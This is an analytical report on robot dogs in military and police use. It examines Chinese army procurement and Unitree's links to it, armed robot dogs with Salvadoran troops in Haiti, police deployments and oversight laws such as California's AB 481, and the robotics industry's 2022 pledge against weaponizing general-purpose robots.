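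Procurement records provide evidence of the army's plans independent of television. In November 2024 the army issued a tender for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs* (2025). Reuters couldn't find out whether anyone had supplied them. It also saw a dozen tenders from 2025 that mentioned AI models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba.

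The headline comes from a website that republished the Reuters story, and it overstates the story. Reuters linked DeepSeek to a Norinco military vehicle and to research on drone swarms and battle planning, but not to any particular robot dog.

DeepSeek's best-known models are language models, which could perhaps turn a soldier's order into a destination for a robot dog but wouldn't control how it walks. DeepSeek releases its model weights publicly, so the army could run them without the company's help, although the US State Department says that DeepSeek has helped willingly. The public software that appears in these tenders is therefore a language model, not the walking code that people worry about.

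Younten cites another procurement report, which said that the army tried to buy Nvidia chips for a robot dog. He takes this as a step towards robots that decide for themselves whether a person is an enemy. That is possible, but a robot also needs a capable chip to process data from its cameras and lidar, so the attempted purchase is weak evidence about whether a person or the robot would control a weapon.

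### Does Unitree sell to the army?

Unitree says its products are for civilian use and that it doesn't sell to the Chinese military. It signed the 2022 pledge against arming robots. It didn't answer questions from Kharon or Reuters about the exercises. Austin Wang, a political scientist at RAND, told Kharon that the company may legally have to stay silent, since Chinese rules from March 2025 restrict what anyone can publish about the military.

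Kharon's evidence of *state* support is strong. Unitree was close to collapse in 2017 when emergency funding "brought it back to life", according to a government document. Hangzhou subsidises the company heavily, and the investment arm of the state-owned China Mobile took part in its June 2025 funding round. Unitree's founder was one of six entrepreneurs whom Xi Jinping invited to speak at a closed meeting in February 2025. But the Chinese state supports many technology companies, so this support doesn't show that it ordered weapons from Unitree.

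Unitree's customer list is stronger evidence. Kharon examined procurement data from 2018 to May 2025 and found at least eight universities that had bought from Unitree and held licences for classified defence work. At least five were on American or Canadian export control lists. North University of China stated in December 2022 that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology". This is the most damaging evidence because the buyer itself gave a military purpose, but it doesn't show that Unitree knew of that purpose or that the robots went on to a military unit.

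Two later publications claim more than this. Younten writes that Unitree confirmed it had supplied army formations through universities, citing Kharon. But Kharon reported no such confirmation and wrote that it "remains unclear" how the army got its robots. Singleton and colleagues write that military institutions have sought robot-dog services through firms including Unitree, citing the Reuters story on DeepSeek. That story mentions the 2024 tender and, separately, Unitree's robots in drills, but doesn't connect the company to the tender.

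The footage doesn't establish that Unitree supplies the Chinese army, because anyone can order its robots and an army can get them without dealing with the company. US Marines fired a rocket from a Unitree Go1, but this isn't taken as evidence that Unitree supplies the Marine Corps. In early 2026, robots that looked identical to Unitree's B2 supported soldiers at an Emirati–Azerbaijani exercise, according to Janes (2026).

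Public evidence shows that the Chinese army has used Unitree's robots and that defence-linked universities have bought them, but not that Unitree sold any to the army. Unitree's denial may well be accurate, but it offers limited reassurance because an army that can get a $1,600 robot through a reseller or a university doesn't need a contract with the manufacturer.

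## Robot dogs in Gaza, Ukraine and Haiti

Soldiers have used robot dogs in the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, mainly to scout places too dangerous for people to enter. In November 2026, El Salvador's president published a video of robot dogs carrying rifles alongside Salvadoran troops in Haiti. No public footage from Haiti shows a robot dog firing.

### Gaza

The Israeli army uses the Vision 60, the Ghost Robotics model that US Marines have tested with rifles. In March 2024 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that soldiers in Gaza were testing the robots by sending them to search buildings and tunnels before people or live dogs went in. The operator stays outside and watches the camera feed, so a booby trap destroys the robot instead of killing someone.

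Legs help a robot climb stairs and cross rubble. Tunnels are harder because earth and concrete weaken radio signals, and an operator at the entrance can lose contact after a few bends. The robot then has to find its own way back, or someone has to go in and retrieve it.

Haaretz described the robots being used for searches, not for shooting. Protesters in Philadelphia, where Ghost Robotics is based, have accused the company of complicity in the killing of Palestinian civilians. That accusation doesn't depend on the robots being armed, since soldiers can use an unarmed robot to find people in a building and then attack them. But the American rifle tests aren't evidence that a Vision 60 shot anyone in Gaza, and that claim would need separate evidence.

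Residents of Gaza and human rights groups use the term "explosive robots" for old armoured personnel carriers that the army fills with explosives, steers into a neighbourhood by remote control and blows up. These tracked vehicles weigh around ten tonnes, so a headline about killer robots in Gaza may not be about robot dogs.

The Vision 60 comes with Ghost Robotics' own walking software, and searching a house doesn't call for anything more.

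### Ukraine

Small robot dogs reached Ukraine in 2024. That summer a British company, Brit Alliance, demonstrated one called BAD One as a scout for trenches and buildings, and a Ukrainian brigade reportedly tried a later version near the eastern town of Toretsk. The robots looked very much like Unitree's Go2. A Russian company had already displayed a robot dog with a rocket launcher at an arms fair near Moscow in August 2022, and observers soon recognised it as a Unitree Go1 under a black cloth cover.

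By 2026 wheeled and tracked robots were doing most of the work on the ground. Noone (2026), in *These terrifying robots could be the future of war*, reported that Ukraine had several thousand ground robots. Most of the robots the two armies use look like flatbed trolleys on caterpillar tracks. Robert Tollast, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, told Noone that four-legged robots were much more likely than humanoids to appear at the front. He was talking about the future, which suggests that the trials of 2024 had not led to wide use.

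The tracked robots at first carried supplies to cut-off positions and brought back the wounded, but now they also fight. According to Noone, the Ukrainian operators of three drones and two ground robots with large-calibre machine guns killed a squad of five Russian soldiers north of Dobropillya, in the Donetsk region, without having to send in any troops. In July 2026 the Ukrainian army landed an armed ground robot, the ARK-1, on the Russian-occupied Kinburn Spit, though the outcome of that raid is unclear.

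Much of the preference for tracks comes down to weight. The retailer Smartgrid México's listing, *Comprar Perro Robot Biónico UNITREE*, gives the Go2 a payload of 8 kg. The American M2 heavy machine gun weighs about 38 kg without its mount or ammunition, nearly all of the 40 kg that Unitree's much larger B2 can carry while walking. Neither robot could carry a wounded adult.

Legs also use power when the robot is standing still. The motors have to hold the body up. Because torque is roughly proportional to current, the heat in a motor with electrical resistance $R$ and current $I$ is

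$$P = R I^2 \propto \tau^2$$

A 15 kg robot dog carrying an 8 kg load in the same stance needs about 1.5 times the motor torque, and its motors give off about 2.4 times the heat. A tracked robot rests on its chassis, so its motors don't have to hold it up. According to Noone, the use of ground robots to hold and retake positions accelerated during 2026, and holding a position means staying there for a long time. A robot dog can lie down to save power, but this puts its camera and any weapon close to the ground.

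Communications are a problem for both kinds of robot. Ukrainian operators increasingly steer ground robots through Starlink, a satellite internet service that is harder to jam than ordinary radio. Starlink cut off the Russian army's use of its terminals in February 2026, which gave Ukraine an advantage. But a satellite terminal needs a view of the sky, so it is little help to a robot dog inside a building, where legs have the clearest advantage over tracks.

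Robots that navigated on their own would depend less on the link. Tollast expects Ukraine to eventually achieve this on a large scale, but even machines with the latest vision systems have trouble crossing the churned-up ground between the armies. A publicly available control policy trained to walk on rough terrain might keep a robot dog upright in a shell crater, but it wouldn't choose a route across the field or let the robot carry a heavier gun.

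### Rifles at the stadium

Haiti has been in political chaos since its president was murdered in 2021. Gangs control more than 80% of the capital, Port-au-Prince, and 1.5 million people have had to leave their homes, according to *Perros robóticos con fusiles* (Alvy, 2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog Microsiervos. El Salvador has troops there under an agreement with the Haitian government. El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, expanded the operation after four Salvadoran aviation technicians disappeared in an ambush on 18 October 2026. He sent about 2,500 soldiers with armoured vehicles, according to the Newsweek article *Machine-gun-armed robot dogs appear in El Salvador's Haiti offensive* (Matthews, 2026).

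On 12 November, Salvadoran special forces and Haitian police and soldiers took the Sylvio Cator stadium in the city centre. The Haitian police confirmed that they and the Salvadorans had full control of it, according to HaitiLibre's *L'armée du Salvador utilise des chiens robots de combat équipés de fusil*. Bukele said the stadium would serve as a base for moving further into gang territory. He also published a video of the operation showing the robots.

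*Perros robot armados de El Salvador participan en operativo en Haití* (Rodas, 2026) describes two similarly built robot dogs, each with a rifle on its back. One walks down a narrow corridor and climbs steps inside a building. Alvy also noticed a soldier fitting the weapon to a robot before it set off to explore a corridor.

Newsweek's headline calls the weapons machine guns. Alvy thought they looked like the ARAD, an Israeli assault rifle, and the Salvadoran reports also describe rifles. A rifle is more plausible on such a small robot, but all of these descriptions are based only on the video.

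Matthews found no independently verified evidence that a robot fired or engaged gang members. The video also doesn't show whether the robot in the corridor was searching a part of the stadium that soldiers hadn't yet entered, or walking for the camera after they had secured it. HaitiLibre reported more than 20 Salvadoran armoured vehicles and trucks parked inside the stadium, so filming there must have been fairly safe at some point. Bukele's government has published carefully produced videos throughout the campaign, and it chose what to include in this one.

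More footage followed on 29 November in *Con un perro así, nada hay que temer* (2026), a short article from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español. The video, again released by Bukele, shows robot dogs with rifles accompanying Salvadoran special forces. The article doesn't give the place or date of filming. The same day, Bukele posted a message to the gangs in Haitian Creole, promising to leave if they returned the technicians alive and warning that otherwise what came next would not be pretty.

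The robots may therefore be useful to Bukele mainly as a threat, since a gang member who has seen the video can't know whether they work well. They add very little to his army's firepower. HaitiLibre had already reported that Salvadoran helicopters fired rockets at a gang leader's home and headquarters.

Even so, soldiers in Haiti took armed robot dogs on an operation against real opponents, whereas the American and Chinese armies showed them in tests, exercises and demonstrations. The operation was a step towards using them in combat, even if nobody fired the robots' guns.

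### From drug detector to gun carrier

El Salvador's government had introduced robot dogs to the public as something much more harmless. In June 2026 Bukele toured a new airport terminal and met Bartolito, a robot dog that greeted travellers and carried a camera. An employee explained that "the module it has right now" was a substance analyser, which could confirm or rule out a suspicion within minutes (elsalvador.com, *El perro robot que saluda y escanea a viajeros en el aeropuerto*, 2026). By October the customs director, José Benjamín Mayorga, had bought more than five robot dogs and was planning a "squad" of them for the country's borders, according to Prensa Libre's *Bartolito y su "escuadra"* (2026).

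The army's own robot dogs opened the Independence Day parade in San Salvador on 15 September (Figueroa, 2026, *Perros robot de la Fuerza Armada llaman la atención en el desfile*). Matthews writes that El Salvador unveiled a Robotic Canine Unit during these celebrations and initially presented the machines as able to detect and analyse illicit substances. The video from the stadium appeared eight weeks later.

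The drug-detection story may have been a cover, but the customs service and the army are separate users, and nobody has shown that a robot with a substance analyser later carried a rifle. The government may also have changed its plans when the technicians disappeared in October.

Either way, the case shows that a seller can learn little from a buyer's stated purpose. A robot dog's payload is an accessory, so the same machine can carry an analyser and later a gun. El Salvador could have told a seller honestly in June what its robots were for, and the answer could have been out of date by November.

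### How good is the Go2 identification?

Several Spanish-language reports call the robots Unitree Go2s, but the two most detailed both draw on NTN24, a Colombian news channel. Puente (2026), in *Así funcionan los perros robot armados que El Salvador desplegó en Haití*, attributes the identification to NTN24 and says cautiously that the robots "would be" Go2s. Alvy discusses the same NTN24 report but states the identification as fact, without explaining how anyone established it. The two articles so count as one piece of evidence. Matthews reported that, as of mid-November, Salvadoran officials had not disclosed the manufacturer.

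The identification is still plausible. The Go2 is small, cheap and common, and viewers can compare its shape with the robots in the video. An assault rifle usually weighs 3 to 4 kg, well within the Go2's listed payload of 8 kg, but many other robot dogs could carry one too. A serial number, a purchase record or a visible logo, like the one in the Chinese army's video of April 2025, would be much stronger evidence.

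Puente gives a weight of about 15 kg and a top speed of 18 km/h, but these figures describe the commercial Go2, and nobody measured them in Haiti. Smartgrid México lists a lower speed for one version, 3.5 m/s (12.6 km/h).

The robots are probably Go2s, but it is unclear which version. The version matters because only the EDU lets the owner replace the walking software with public code.

### Who controls the weapon?

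When the first reports appeared, Salvadoran officials had not explained how the robots were controlled either. HaitiLibre wrote that nobody knew whether the robots were remote-controlled or autonomous, and Matthews wrote that it was unclear whether the weapons needed a human operator to fire them.

The walk down the corridor is what one would expect from a remote-controlled robot. Firing the rifle would require an additional mechanism that Unitree doesn't supply. The simplest would be a remote trigger for a soldier watching a camera feed. That is the most likely arrangement here, but only because it is simple. The video doesn't confirm it, or even show that the rifles were loaded or that anyone could fire them remotely.

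The Mexican listing advertises "AI for human recognition" on the EDU version of the Go2. Software that detects a person in a camera image could become part of an autonomous weapon, but it doesn't distinguish a gang member from a resident hiding in the same building, and it isn't connected to a gun. There is no evidence that El Salvador used it in an autonomous weapon.

An operator with a remote trigger wouldn't remove the danger to civilians. He would judge a stranger through a small camera close to the ground, perhaps in poor light and with a delayed picture. But he wouldn't be in danger himself, so he could wait longer before shooting. Which effect matters more depends on his orders and training, which El Salvador hasn't described in any detail.

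### What a small state can buy

El Salvador has about six million people and is not known for making robots, but if its machines are Go2s, it could buy them ready-made. Alvy puts the retail price at between $1,600 and $4,500. Smartgrid México lists a Go2 EDU with a camera and a remote control for "$14,311.99", including tax. The listing doesn't give the currency, but it is probably US dollars, because the same amount in Mexican pesos would be worth well under $1,600, the price of the cheapest Go2.

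| Robot | Approximate price | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| Go2, commercial versions | $1,600 to $4,500 | A robot that walks, without a weapon |
| Go2 EDU | $14,300, if the listing is in US dollars | The same, with access for the buyer's own software |
| Vision 60 | More than $165,000 | A larger, sturdier robot, without a weapon |
| CODiAQ | $464,000 per robot | Robot, two weapon modules, training and support |

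A government could buy about 100 Go2s, at $4,500 each, for the price of one CODiAQ, the American special operations robot. The Go2s would be far less capable, and the price doesn't include rifles, mounts or a safe way to fire them. But a president who wants two armed robots in a video, or a few to send down corridors, doesn't need a CODiAQ.

Alvy notes that turning a commercial robot into a walking weapon is not easy, but an army already has rifles and people who maintain them, and it can hire a contractor for the rest. The US Marines have fired rockets from Unitree robots, and so has a Chinese vocational college with military help. The 2022 pledge doesn't bind an army that gets one of these robots through a shop or a middleman.

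A cheap robot dog is also better suited to Haiti than to Ukraine. Inside a stadium, distances are short, there are stairs, and the operator can stay close enough for an ordinary radio link. Haitian gangs are unlikely to have jamming equipment comparable to the Russian army's. A machine that would get stuck in the mud or lose its signal near Dobropillya may be adequate in a corridor in Port-au-Prince.

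The robots in the footage walked on hard floors and climbed steps with a light load, which a commercial robot dog's stock controller can do, so nothing shown required public walking code. El Salvador could have bought the EDU version and trained its own policy to cope better with a rifle's weight and recoil, but this would have taken engineers, a workstation and some weeks of testing, and the benefit doesn't appear in the videos. Footage of a robot firing repeatedly while walking would make a custom controller somewhat more likely, since recoil disturbs balance much more than a few steps do.

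Open research may still have helped El Salvador indirectly, because the earlier American work on electric legs helped make robots like the Go2 cheap. Restricting today's training code wouldn't undo that.

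## Robot dogs in police work

Police mostly use robot dogs as Israeli soldiers did in Gaza, to look inside a building before a person goes in. By November 2025 more than 60 bomb squads and tactical (SWAT) teams in the United States and Canada were using Boston Dynamics' Spot, according to company figures in The Star's *A US$100,000 robot dog is becoming standard in policing* (2025). The United States alone has around 18,000 police agencies, so Spot is still rare outside these specialist teams.

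An officer steers the robot while the stock controller handles the walking. Police had not adopted the higher levels of autonomy found in factories and on military bases, according to the Criminal Justice Technology Testing and Evaluation Center's *Quadruped Robots for Law Enforcement Applications*, a guide funded by the US Justice Department. Nobody has reported a police force replacing the stock controller with public code, and a force that wants to send a camera upstairs has no reason to replace it. Arguments about police robots mostly concern what the robots carry and where officers may send them.

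### Dallas and San Francisco

Bomb squads have used ground robots since the 1980s, and armed police robots became a public issue years before any police force had a robot dog. In July 2016 a sniper in Dallas killed five police officers. After negotiations failed, police killed him by sending a wheeled robot towards him with an explosive and detonating it remotely. Some people worried about militarised policing and harm to bystanders, while others thought such a killing acceptable in rare cases where it saves lives. The robot was an ordinary remote-controlled machine and did not depend on advances in walking software.

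In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 8–3 to let police use robots with explosive charges against dangerous suspects when lives were at stake. Officers would first have had to try other means, and only a few senior officials could have given permission, according to Pusic and Garon (2024) in *Robot Dogs for Surveillance and Policing*. The board reversed the decision about a week later, after a public outcry.

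San Francisco voted on the matter because a new state law, Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481), required the city to approve a policy for its police department's military equipment. Residents could therefore object before anyone there used a robot this way, whereas Dallas residents learned of the option after police had used it.

### How AB 481 works

AB 481 has applied since 2022. Its definition of military equipment includes remotely controlled ground vehicles, even unarmed ones, so it covers robot dogs. A police department that wants one has to follow these steps:

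1. The department writes a policy that describes the robot, its cost, the permitted uses, the training officers need and how the public can complain.
2. It puts the draft on its website at least 30 days before a public hearing.
3. The city council votes at a public meeting. It may approve the policy only if it finds that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, and that the policy protects civil rights. For a purchase, it must also find the robot reasonably cost-effective.
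4. Each year the department publishes a report on how it used the equipment, what it cost, and any complaints or breaches of the policy. It then holds a public meeting where residents can ask questions.
5. The council reviews the report and votes on whether to renew its approval.

A sheriff's office gets approval from the county's board of supervisors instead of the council. The department needs approval before accepting a donated robot as well as before buying one, which matters because private foundations have paid for several police Spot robots.

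AB 481 doesn't ban any equipment. A council can approve an armed robot if it makes the required findings, as San Francisco's briefly did. It can also approve a vague policy, which leaves few standards for judging the department in the annual report.

### Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Commission, a civilian board, approved the use of a Spot robot dog in November 2022. The city council voted 8–4 in May 2023 to accept the robot as a donation, after more than an hour of public comment against it, according to ABC7's *LAPD 'robot dog'* (2023). The Los Angeles Police Foundation, a non-profit group, paid the $277,917 cost.

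LAPD's *“QUGV” Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle* (2023) limits the robot to situations such as hostage-taking, barricaded suspects, explosives and natural disasters, and forbids officers from arming it. Only the SWAT team may use it, and each use requires approval from both the commander at the scene and the head of the counter-terrorism bureau, or a deputy. The council also required quarterly reports, which it later reduced to two a year, and kept the power to suspend the programme.

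One of the first recorded uses came in August 2023, when a wounded, armed man was holding out in a shopping centre. *A look at the new high tech policing tools LAPD is using* (Hayes, 2023) reports that Spot removed two weapons from near him after a wheeled robot had failed, and officers then arrested him. This is better evidence that legs are useful than most police anecdotes, because the department tried its older robot first.

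The Los Angeles Police Commission's *Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle Yearly Inspection Report* (2025) describes all four uses between July 2024 and June 2025:

| Date | Situation | What the robot did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2024 | Search for burglary suspects after a police shooting | Crossed an overgrown yard and opened a door, but a camera fault stopped it at another | Officers finished the search with a police dog and found nobody |
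| 21 December 2024 | Man wanted for an assault with a sword | Searched a neighbour's apartment and scanned a pile of belongings for body heat | He came out and police arrested him |
| 11 February 2025 | Armed man thought to be in a shed | Searched around the shed and kept him in view when he came out with a pistol | He fled, and police arrested him later |
| 27 March 2025 | Apartment building after a police shooting and an arrest | Checked a route through clothes and debris | Officers completed the search |

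In two of the four cases, police had fired before the robot went in, so it couldn't have prevented those shootings. In February the robot let an officer watch a man with a pistol from a distance, which is the situation its supporters have in mind. But the operator didn't record through the robot, and the footage police kept came from his body camera. A department that wants to show that such a robot reduces danger should at least save its video.

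If the robot lasts five years and SWAT uses it four times a year, the purchase price alone comes to about $13,900 per use. That may be worth paying if the robot occasionally saves a life, but the report doesn't make this comparison. The police department also assessed its own compliance and found that it had followed every rule.

### New York

The New York Police Department got its first Spot in December 2020 under a contract worth about $94,000, and nicknamed it Digidog. Officers sent it to an apparent hostage situation in the Bronx and later took it into a public housing building in Manhattan. Critics objected to its cost and to police using a walking camera. The department ended the contract on 22 April 2021.

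Two years later Mayor Eric Adams, a former police officer, brought Digidog back. The city spent about $750,000 on two robots and supporting technology, according to Pusic and Garon, and took the money from assets that police had seized. Adams said officers would send the robots in to face armed, barricaded suspects.

New York's rule is weaker than California's because the city council doesn't get a vote on the equipment. The Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 makes police publish a draft policy at least 90 days before they use a new surveillance technology. The public has 45 days to comment, and the police commissioner must consider the comments before publishing the final version.

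The NYPD never wrote a separate policy for Digidog, arguing that its existing policy on "situational awareness cameras" covered the robot. *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024), from the New York City Department of Investigation, rejected that argument because a robot dog has distinct capabilities. It also found that the 2023 robots had new features, which police should at least have described in an addendum. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York campaign group, also rejected the argument, saying "you can’t call it just another camera" in *S.T.O.P. Welcomes OIG Report On NYPD Violations of Surveillance Transparency Law*.

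The investigators made seven recommendations. Police accepted five, including a separate policy for Digidog, according to February 2025 testimony (citymeetings.nyc, 2025). They rejected the two that went beyond what the law requires: to track how officers use surveillance equipment, and to say in each policy how the technology might affect protected groups such as racial minorities. Without records of use, outsiders will struggle to find out whether police send Digidog to some neighbourhoods more than others.

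### Massachusetts

The Massachusetts State Police deployed a Spot twice during a trial, not counting tests, according to Government Fleet. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts urged the force to write a policy on robots. The force later bought one Spot in 2020 and another in 2022, mostly with state grants. Both belong to its bomb squad, and one helped assess a chemical accident at a middle school. Massachusetts doesn't appear to have had a statewide equivalent of AB 481, so the clearest outside restriction was Boston Dynamics' sales terms, which forbid customers to arm the robot.

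On 6 March 2024 police sent a Spot called Roscoe and two bomb-disposal robots into a house in Barnstable, on Cape Cod. Fortune (2024) reports that troopers steered Roscoe through the two main floors and then found a person with a rifle in the basement. He knocked the robot over twice and shot it three times, which cut off its communications. He then fired at one of the other robots and at a swimming pool outside. Police used tear gas and arrested him.

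State police called the incident "a stark example of the benefits" of robots that can open doors and climb stairs. Roscoe had located an armed man and been hit by three bullets that the man might otherwise have fired at an officer. Officers might not have gone into the basement without the robot, since they could have waited or used the tear gas earlier. But of all the police cases, this one comes closest to showing that a robot took gunfire in an officer's place.

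### A police robot for $5,000

Most small departments cannot afford Spot. Police in Pullman, Washington; Port St. Lucie, Florida; and Topeka, Kansas, have bought Unitree robots instead, according to The Wire China. Topeka paid $5,360 for its first in 2025 and $4,625.50 each for two more. The Los Angeles Spot cost about 19 times as much as the three together.

Topeka's officers send the robots into dangerous places first, for example when a suspect has barricaded himself in. A police spokesman said other companies had "a much better overall product" that the department couldn't afford. If the robots are Go2s, the price suggests they are the ordinary version, so the department probably couldn't run a public walking policy on them.

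The low price weakens one of the main checks on police robots. Pusic and Garon argued that cost alone was a strong reason to limit adoption, since hostage situations and bomb scares are rare. Their argument is persuasive for a $278,000 robot but much less so for a $5,000 one, which a department may be able to buy without much debate. AB 481 applies whatever the price, but most states have no such law.

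Cheap robots also pose a security risk. In September 2025 researchers showed that they could hack a Unitree humanoid over Bluetooth, and that the robot sent audio and visual data to servers in China. They tested only a humanoid, so this doesn't show that Topeka's robots do the same. Unitree told The Wire China that it doesn't obtain private data without the user's authorisation. Still, a police robot films inside people's homes, so a department should check where the video goes before using one. New federal limits on foreign robots may also make these cheap models harder to replace.

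### Apartment patrols in Atlanta

Undaunted, a private start-up founded in 2025, has far more robot dogs in metro Atlanta than any American police force is known to have. It had 134 in apartment complexes there by October 2026, according to 95.5 WSB's *Robot dog helps lead police to arrest metro Atlanta murder suspect* (2026). The robots carry cameras and speakers but no weapons. Human operators, many of them in the Philippines, steer the robots and talk to people through them, Matthews reported.

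Hypepotamus' *Undaunted, A New Startup From The Atlanta Ventures Studio, Takes on Security* gives a starting price of $2,500 a month. If that buys round-the-clock cover, the robot costs about $3.40 an hour, less than half the federal minimum wage. At that price, landlords might choose a robot over a guard, although a guard can also give first aid or let the fire brigade in.

On 2 July 2026 a drive-by shooting in DeKalb County, next to Atlanta, killed a 13-year-old boy and a 45-year-old man. Police gave Undaunted a description and asked whether its robot dogs had recorded anyone who matched. The company found a close-up of a man's face and shared it. Police announced two arrests in August, according to WSB-TV's *Police credit assistance of robotic security dogs for murder suspects’ captures* (2026).

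Headline writers credited the robot with a larger role than detectives did. A police spokeswoman told Newsweek that the video was "one piece of evidence" in the identification and arrests. The robot didn't chase or recognise anyone, and a fixed camera in the right place might have produced the same picture. But a robot can move closer to a face, which may have mattered here.

By late July, DeKalb officers could access the robots through the department's Real Time Crime Center, a control room that brings together camera feeds, according to 95.5 WSB's *Robots join DeKalb County police in crime-fighting efforts* (2026). Undaunted had wanted this kind of arrangement for some time. Hunyar's *Flock-Connected RoboDogs* includes an email, obtained through a public records request, in which the company's founder asked Atlanta police for a simple way to share footage. Hunyar's blog is openly hostile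 to the company, but the email supports this claim. He also identifies the robots as Unitree Go2s, which is plausible given the price but needs better evidence.

Because landlords hire these robots, police can use a patrolling camera without buying one. Even in California, a landlord wouldn't need a council vote to hire one, though AB 481 might apply if police formally agreed to use the robots. Tenants have less say over the robots than voters would, since they can't vote out a landlord.

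### The border and other countries

The US Department of Homeland Security announced in 2022 that it was testing Ghost Robotics' machines to carry cameras over rough ground on patrols near the Mexican border. There is little public evidence that regular patrols followed. At a border security fair in 2024, the department presented NEO, a robot dog for use in raids. NEO carries an antenna that overloads the wireless network in a suspect's home, which disables devices such as security cameras, according to Fortune (2024). A rule against weapons isn't enough, because a payload that can't injure anyone, such as this antenna, may still cut off a household's cameras and internet connection.

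Police abroad have used robot dogs for dangerous inspections and crowd control. Dutch police use Spot at drug laboratories, where chemicals could harm officers, and German police and fire officials used it to examine ruins after a fire in Essen, according to Boston Dynamics. In Shanghai, robot dogs patrolled streets and apartment corridors during the 2022 Covid lockdown and told residents to stay inside. Pusic and Garon name DJI as the developer of the Shanghai robots, which is doubtful because DJI makes drones and is not known for robot dogs.

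Dubai's police have been more cautious. They displayed a prototype in 2018, but an officer said in 2024 that robots still couldn't match live police dogs. In the meantime the force had put cameras on the live dogs.

### Distance, time and fewer shootings

The main argument for police robot dogs is that they give officers more time. An officer facing an armed man may have a second to decide whether to shoot. A robot's operator, who is out of danger, can keep watching while colleagues negotiate or wait for the man to come out.

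In October 2022 police in St. Petersburg, Florida, used a Spot to look into a car under a motorway bridge, where a kidnapper was holding his son. A drone had connection problems there, and police snipers couldn't see into the vehicle. The robot's video showed where the two were and that the man didn't have a gun. Officers used this information to plan the rescue, which succeeded. A private foundation had paid $226,000 for the robot and its accessories.

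This advantage disappears when police have to act at once. A robot takes time to set up, and it may slip on a smooth floor or fail to open a heavy door. A Massachusetts operator told The Star that Spot's battery lasts about an hour and a half, which is shorter than many standoffs. Robot dogs are therefore most useful when police have already surrounded a building and can wait.

There is no good evidence on whether robot dogs reduce shootings overall. The public record consists mostly of individual incidents described by the police or the seller, who both have reasons to publicise successes. Many standoffs end without gunfire anyway, so a peaceful arrest doesn't show that the robot made the difference. A fair test would compare standoffs where police used a robot dog with similar ones where they didn't, including some where they used a drone or a tracked robot instead. Even Los Angeles, with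 four uses a year, has too few cases to do this alone, but the 60 or more teams that have Spot could pool their records.

### Surveillance, unequal use and widening purpose

Civil liberties groups worry that robot dogs will bring police cameras into places that fixed cameras don't reach. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Newsweek that robots like those in Atlanta could extend police surveillance into places where people live. Beryl Lipton, a researcher at the group, dislikes the word "dog" because it makes police technology sound like a pet. The worry about surveillance has a stronger basis in Atlanta, where robots patrol around people's homes, than in Los Angeles, where police reported four tactical uses in a year.

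Unequal use is harder to assess. One opponent in Los Angeles objected that public housing was among the first places where officials used such robots, LAist reported. Undaunted's founder says the company puts its robots in affordable housing because crime has driven tenants away, according to WSB-TV. Poorer tenants may get protection that their landlord couldn't otherwise afford, but also more surveillance than people in richer areas. Four incidents in Los Angeles are too few to reveal a pattern, and New York's police declined to include in their policies the kind of tracking that could reveal one.

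The evidence that the uses of police robots expand over time is mixed. Los Angeles has kept its robot to the original list of uses, and the city council requires regular reports, which make any departure easier to notice. In Atlanta, landlords hired robots to deter trespassers and thieves, and within about a year police could look through the robots' cameras. San Francisco police bought their ground robots for other work and later asked for permission to kill with them.

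Lipton argues that the public can't rely on a manufacturer's goodwill and needs laws on how police may use these machines. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, accepts police robots in situations that a force has specified in writing beforehand, but warns that overuse would make police seem less human and damage their ties with the public. California's AB 481 already requires such written limits. Elsewhere the rules are patchy. Pusic and Garon cite an ACLU count of 23 American jurisdictions that had passed laws giving communities some control over police surveillance. These laws covered about 17.7 million people, roughly one American in 19.

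## The 2022 pledge not to arm general-purpose robots

On 6 October 2022, six robotics companies, including Unitree, published an open letter promising not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. Chinese soldiers and US Marines have since armed Unitree's robots, but whether Unitree broke its promise depends on the letter's exact wording.

### The video and the signatories

In July 2022 a video of a Unitree robot dog with a gun on its back spread online. Military Times (2022) linked it to Alexander Atamanov, a Russian entrepreneur. A month later, a Unitree Go1 carrying a rocket launcher appeared at an arms fair near Moscow. Unitree replied that its products were only for civilian use, but it couldn't trace that robot and blamed resellers, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*.

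The signatories probably had cases like these in mind. They wrote of "a small number of people" who had publicised "makeshift efforts" to arm robots on general sale. Daily Dot thought this was aimed at Ghost Robotics, which had displayed a Vision 60 with a rifle the year before. But a professional gunmaker's weapon isn't makeshift, and Boston Dynamics' chief executive, Robert Playter, spoke of "individuals" in his statement for Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022). The video didn't start the project, though, since Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) describes about a year of discussions between the companies.

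Business Wire's *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) lists the same six signatories as Axios. Three of them, Boston Dynamics, ANYbotics and Unitree, make robot dogs. Agility Robotics makes two-legged warehouse robots, and Clearpath Robotics makes wheeled research vehicles. Open Robotics maintained the Robot Operating System (ROS), free software that many laboratories use to connect a robot's sensors, motors and programs. Fortune (2022) noted that Ghost Robotics and Tesla did not sign.

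### What the companies promised

In Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, the companies promise that they won't weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics, and that they "will not support others to do so".

The pledge does not define "general-purpose". The closest it comes is a warning about arming robots that are "widely available to the public" and can reach places where people live and work. Unitree's Go2 clearly fits that description, but a robot designed for combat and sold only to armies does not, so a signatory could build one and argue that the pledge didn't cover it.

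The pledge not to "support others" in weaponizing robots would rule out designing a gun mount for a customer, and probably also repairing a robot that the company knows to be armed. It is less clear whether selling an ordinary robot to an army that later adds a rifle counts as support. The signatories asked the rest of the industry to make a broader promise not to "enable" the attachment of weapons, but their own pledge doesn't use that word.

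Unitree publishes code for training robots to walk under a licence that allows military use, and anyone can download ROS without telling Open Robotics what it is for. A company can keep its promise about software by refusing to help a weapons maker adapt the code, but it can't stop the weapons maker from downloading it, because the pledge is not part of the licence.

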